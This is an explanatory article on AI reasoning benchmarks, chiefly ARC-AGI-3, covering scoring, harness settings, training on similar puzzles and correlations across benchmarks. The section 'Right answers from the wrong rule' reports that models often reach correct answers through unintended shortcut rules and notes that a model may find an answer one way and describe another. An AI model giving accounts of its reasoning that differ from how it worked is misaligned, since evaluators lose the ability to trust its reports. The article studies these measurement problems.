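| ARC-AGI-1 | 2019 | A few pairs of grids that share one rule | 30 seconds |
| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | The same format, with several steps or interacting rules | 5 minutes |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | A game with several levels and no instructions | 7 minutes per attempt |

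Early programs solved some ARC-AGI-1 puzzles by trying huge numbers of combinations of simple operations. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025) designed ARC-AGI-2 to make such brute-force search less useful while keeping the puzzles solvable by ordinary people.

ARC-AGI-3 is a much bigger change. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid and can press a few keys or click on a cell, but nobody explains what the controls do or how to win. The player has to experiment, notice what changes, guess the goal and plan a way to reach it. Later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones. Blocksworld prompts state the actions and the goal, so they test only planning.

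The score depends on how many actions a player takes. For each completed level it is roughly

level score = (h / a)²,

where h is the number of actions in a baseline set by human testers and a is the number the AI took. If the baseline is 10 actions, an AI that takes 20 gets 25% and one that takes 100 would get 1%. In practice, the test stops a model that has used five times the human number. Later levels count for more, and there is a cap on the credit for beating the baseline.

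A score of 60% therefore doesn't mean that a model solved 60% of the games. The claim that humans can solve 100% of the games also doesn't mean that every person can solve all of them. Ten people tried each game, and ARC Prize considered a game for inclusion if at least two of them finished it. OpenAI later estimated from the official logs that the average tester would score 48% on the public games.

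### From 3% to 92.5%, and from 0.5% to 62.7%

Larger pretrained models made little progress on ARC-AGI-1. The winner of a 2020 competition solved about 20% of the private puzzles by brute-force search, and the best entry in 2024 reached 53.5% with test-time training, which adjusts a model's weights during the test. In December 2024 a preview of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 76% on another set of puzzles at low effort and 88% at high effort. ARC Prize reports that models without reasoning at test time still did poorly on ARC-AGI-1 in March 2026. It concludes that these models can only memorise and interpolate, but the limits of a single pass could also explain some of the failures.

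On ARC-AGI-2, o3 scored 3.0% in May 2025. A team from Nvidia later won the 2025 competition with 24%, using a model with only 4 billion parameters trained on artificially generated puzzles. GPT-5.6 Sol reportedly scored 92.5% in July 2026.

When ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. By July, GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 7.8%. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September under the same kind of test conditions. These scores come from 55 "semi-private" games, which are harder than the public ones. ARC Prize does not publish them but has to show them to models through their developers' servers. If OpenAI's estimate for human testers is about right, Astra probably scored better than an average person would.

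### How the harness changes the score

A harness is the software that connects a model to a task. In ARC-AGI-3, it sends the model each new state of the game, carries out the action the model chooses, and controls how much of the earlier conversation the model can still see.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) argued that the official harness made models forget too much. The harness discarded a model's private reasoning after every action, keeping only the moves and brief notes, and dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI changed both settings so that GPT-5.6 Sol kept its reasoning and replaced a long history with a summary (compaction). Its score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote only about a sixth as much.

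ARC Prize then tested Astra both ways. Its Standard harness works the same way for every company's models, while the Provider Adapter uses the memory features that a model's developer built for it:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Cost | Provider Adapter | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | $49,791 | 96.7% | $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5% | $38,166 | 98.0% | $21,298 |
| High | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 |
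| Maximum | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 |

The adapter runs were also cheaper, so greater spending on computation can't explain their higher scores. Reasoning effort greatly affected scores in the Standard harness but made hardly any difference in the adapter. With effort set to "none", there should be little hidden reasoning to preserve, so compaction may account for much of the adapter's gain at that setting. In the Standard harness, Astra oddly did better with no hidden reasoning than with a little, perhaps because it wrote more of its reasoning in the visible notes, which the harness keeps.

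Whether the adapter gives unfair help depends on what one wants to measure. People remember their own thoughts while they play, and customers use Astra with these memory features on, so removing them seems an artificial handicap. ARC Prize replies that a future AGI should be able to decide for itself what to write down, and that a common interface makes models comparable. It now publishes both scores.

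Neither harness contains strategies for particular games, which would be a much more serious problem. A team at Duke University built a harness around a small set of public games. With it, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another. The team had apparently built much of what the model needed for the first game into the harness.

The harness doesn't explain all of Astra's improvement over GPT-5.6 Sol either. Many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, but TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that these scores came from different harnesses. In the Standard harness, Sol scored 7.8% and Astra 62.7%. With memory features for both models, Sol scored 38.3% on the easier public games and Astra scored 99.9% on the harder semi-private ones.

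### Practice on similar puzzles

Even when the test puzzles are private, a developer can have a model invent and solve similar ones, check the solutions automatically, and train the model on the reasoning that succeeded. After millions of puzzles, the private ones may differ little from those the model has trained on. ARC Prize believes something like this has happened with ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, whether or not developers intended it.

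Its evidence comes from Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. The test represents colours as digits, and the prompt mentions neither ARC-AGI nor what the digits stand for. The model's reasoning still used green for 3 and magenta for 6, as ARC does. This is strong evidence that Gemini had seen ARC material in training, but far weaker evidence of how much that raised its score, because a model could have picked up the public colour code from articles and software about the puzzles.

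ARC-AGI-3 should be harder to practise for, because it has only 25 public games and ARC Prize deliberately gave the private ones different mechanics. Still, OpenAI was studying the public games by July, and outsiders can't easily check whether Astra trained on games like them. General practice with unfamiliar games might have helped too, though it is less clear that this should count against a model, because learning how to explore a new game is close to the ability the test is meant to measure.

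### Right answers from the wrong rule

A model can also solve a puzzle with a rule its designer didn't intend. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) looked for this using ConceptARC, a set of simpler puzzles built around 16 ideas such as "above and below". They asked three reasoning models for the rule as well as the answer, then classified the rules by hand.

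The small puzzle about the middle cell shows how a shortcut can arise. A model usually receives the colours as digits, so the examples become 2, 5, 9 → 5 and 1, 4, 7 → 4. The rule "take the second-smallest number" fits both, but in the test row, 6, 3, 8, it gives 6 (magenta) instead of 3 (green). Claude Sonnet 4 gave a similar rule for a real puzzle of this kind, and that rule happened to produce the right answer.

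With text input and no tools, o3 got 77% of the answers right, compared with 73% for people. When it could also use Python, its accuracy was about the same, and roughly 27% of its correct answers came with an unintended or wrong rule, compared with about 7% for people. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because people saw coloured pictures and so couldn't take shortcuts based on digits, and about 19% of their correct answers came with no rule or one too unclear to classify. The stated rules matched the models' answers in over 90% of the cases that Beger and colleagues checked, but a model may still find an answer in one way and describe another.

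When the puzzles were shown as images, by contrast, scores understated how well the models found rules, because the models often misjudged the size of the grid. With images and Python, o3 stated the intended rule for 40% of the puzzles but got only 29% of the answers right. Gemini 2.5 Pro stated the rule for 23.5% and got 5.8% of the answers right.

More test grids per puzzle should expose more of the shortcuts. In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) generated 1,600 new puzzles, each with ten test grids. The best of the open models they tried, Qwen3.5-27B, got 63.5% of the grids right, but every model got all ten right on fewer than 24% of the puzzles.

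Strict scoring explains part of this gap. If each grid were an independent attempt with a 63.5% chance of success, a model would get all ten right on only about 1% of puzzles. If a model instead applied the correct rule to every grid in a puzzle or failed on all of them, it would get all ten right on 63.5% of puzzles. The actual figure lies between these two, which suggests that models often used a rule that worked for only some grids, or made mistakes in applying the right one.

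Mondorf and colleagues also found that the models' activations grouped puzzles by operation, such as moving or recolouring an object, even when the rules were quite different. The groups matched the 16 intended ideas much less closely. This suggests that the models have learned abstractions that apply beyond single puzzles, but the grouping alone doesn't show that the models use those abstractions to find the answers.

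### What Astra's score says about AGI

At Astra's launch, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said people may later decide that AGI was created around this time, perhaps with this model, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. OpenAI also says Astra has reached the ceiling of ARC-AGI-3. Marcus disputed within days that Astra is AGI, according to the newspaper Expansión.

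ARC Prize takes a position in between. It calls Astra a step change and says the model has passed the test of figuring out how an unfamiliar world works and achieving goals in it. But it does not claim that Astra is AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite endings, while the real world is far more open-ended.

The replays contain good evidence of planning. Astra invented a shorthand to keep track of objects, rules and unfinished plans. In one game it wrote down a plan to extend one mechanism, retract another and then shorten the first. In a separate test where it could run code, it wrote a maze solver for one game and later added programs to deal with guards and moving patrols. Stored solutions can't easily explain this, since Astra had to work out each game's rules before it could plan.

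Astra was also efficient. With the Provider Adapter and maximum effort, it used fewer actions than the median successful person on 96% of levels, and about half as many per level on average. Before ARC-AGI-3 launched, ARC Prize had expected efficiency to continue to distinguish people from AI.

However, the measure counts only what a player does inside the game, not the enormous amount of text, code and reinforcement learning that went into training Astra beforehand. Astra adapts to a new game faster than most people by this measure, but that doesn't show that it learns more efficiently overall, which is what the chess example was about. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and doing well at a single family of games couldn't establish that.

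### Do scores on unrelated tests rise together?

"General" also has a statistical meaning. If models have a general ability, those that do well on one test should tend to do well on others, even when the tests have little in common. Epoch AI compared 17 benchmarks using rank correlation, which is 1 when the models rank in the same order on two tests and 0 when the orders are unrelated. The median correlation was 0.79 between tests of the same type, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 between tests of different types.

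These correlations are high partly because models have improved over time. Suppose three old models score 10, 12 and 14 on mathematics and 14, 12 and 10 on planning. Three new models score 80, 82 and 84 on mathematics and 84, 82 and 80 on planning. Within each generation, the best model at mathematics is the worst at planning, yet the rank correlation across all six is 0.54. With four such generations it would be 0.89. Epoch AI gives a similar warning about its own results, and notes that current models differ on some tests whose scores correlate strongly over the years.

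The Epoch Capabilities Index puts models on one scale, using scores from 41 benchmarks. Few models have taken every test, so Epoch works out how hard the tests are relative to one another from the models that took more than one. For each test it fits a curve of the same kind as METR's for time horizons:

expected score = 1 / (1 + exp(−s(C − D))),

where C is the model's index value, D is the difficulty of the test and s is how steeply scores rise. If s is 0.2, a model whose index equals the test's difficulty should score 50%, and one that is ten points higher should score 88%.

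One number per model predicts most benchmark scores quite well, as Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* found with an earlier set of 39 tests. "Claudiness", named after Anthropic's models, is a smaller pattern that remains in the scores after removing the effect of general capability. Other analyses have found between one and three factors behind the scores, and the number varies partly because they used different models and tests.

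A common factor is evidence against the view that models improve only on the tests their developers train for, but it can't show that a single reasoning ability produces the scores. Children's vocabulary and running speed both rise with age, although neither causes the other. Similarly, a company that builds a larger model usually also improves its data and its reinforcement learning in many subjects at once. That would raise scores in unrelated subjects together even if the model learned separate procedures for each subject.

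The index also doesn't show how much one model's performance varies between tasks. OpenAI credits GPT-5.6 Sol with solving the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding open problem in mathematics. Yet even with OpenAI's preferred settings, it scored 38.3% on the public ARC-AGI-3 games, below the 48% estimated for the average tester. Qwen3.5-27B solved 83% of Mondorf and colleagues' test grids about finding a centre but only 33% of those about counting. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI #197*, judged GPT-6.2 Astra to be more intelligent than its predecessors but less useful in many ways.

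A common factor also can't predict how models will do on a kind of test that isn't yet in the data. The models that scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026 were among the strongest in the world on existing benchmarks. Those benchmark scores were little help in predicting that failure, or how quickly a later model would overcome it.
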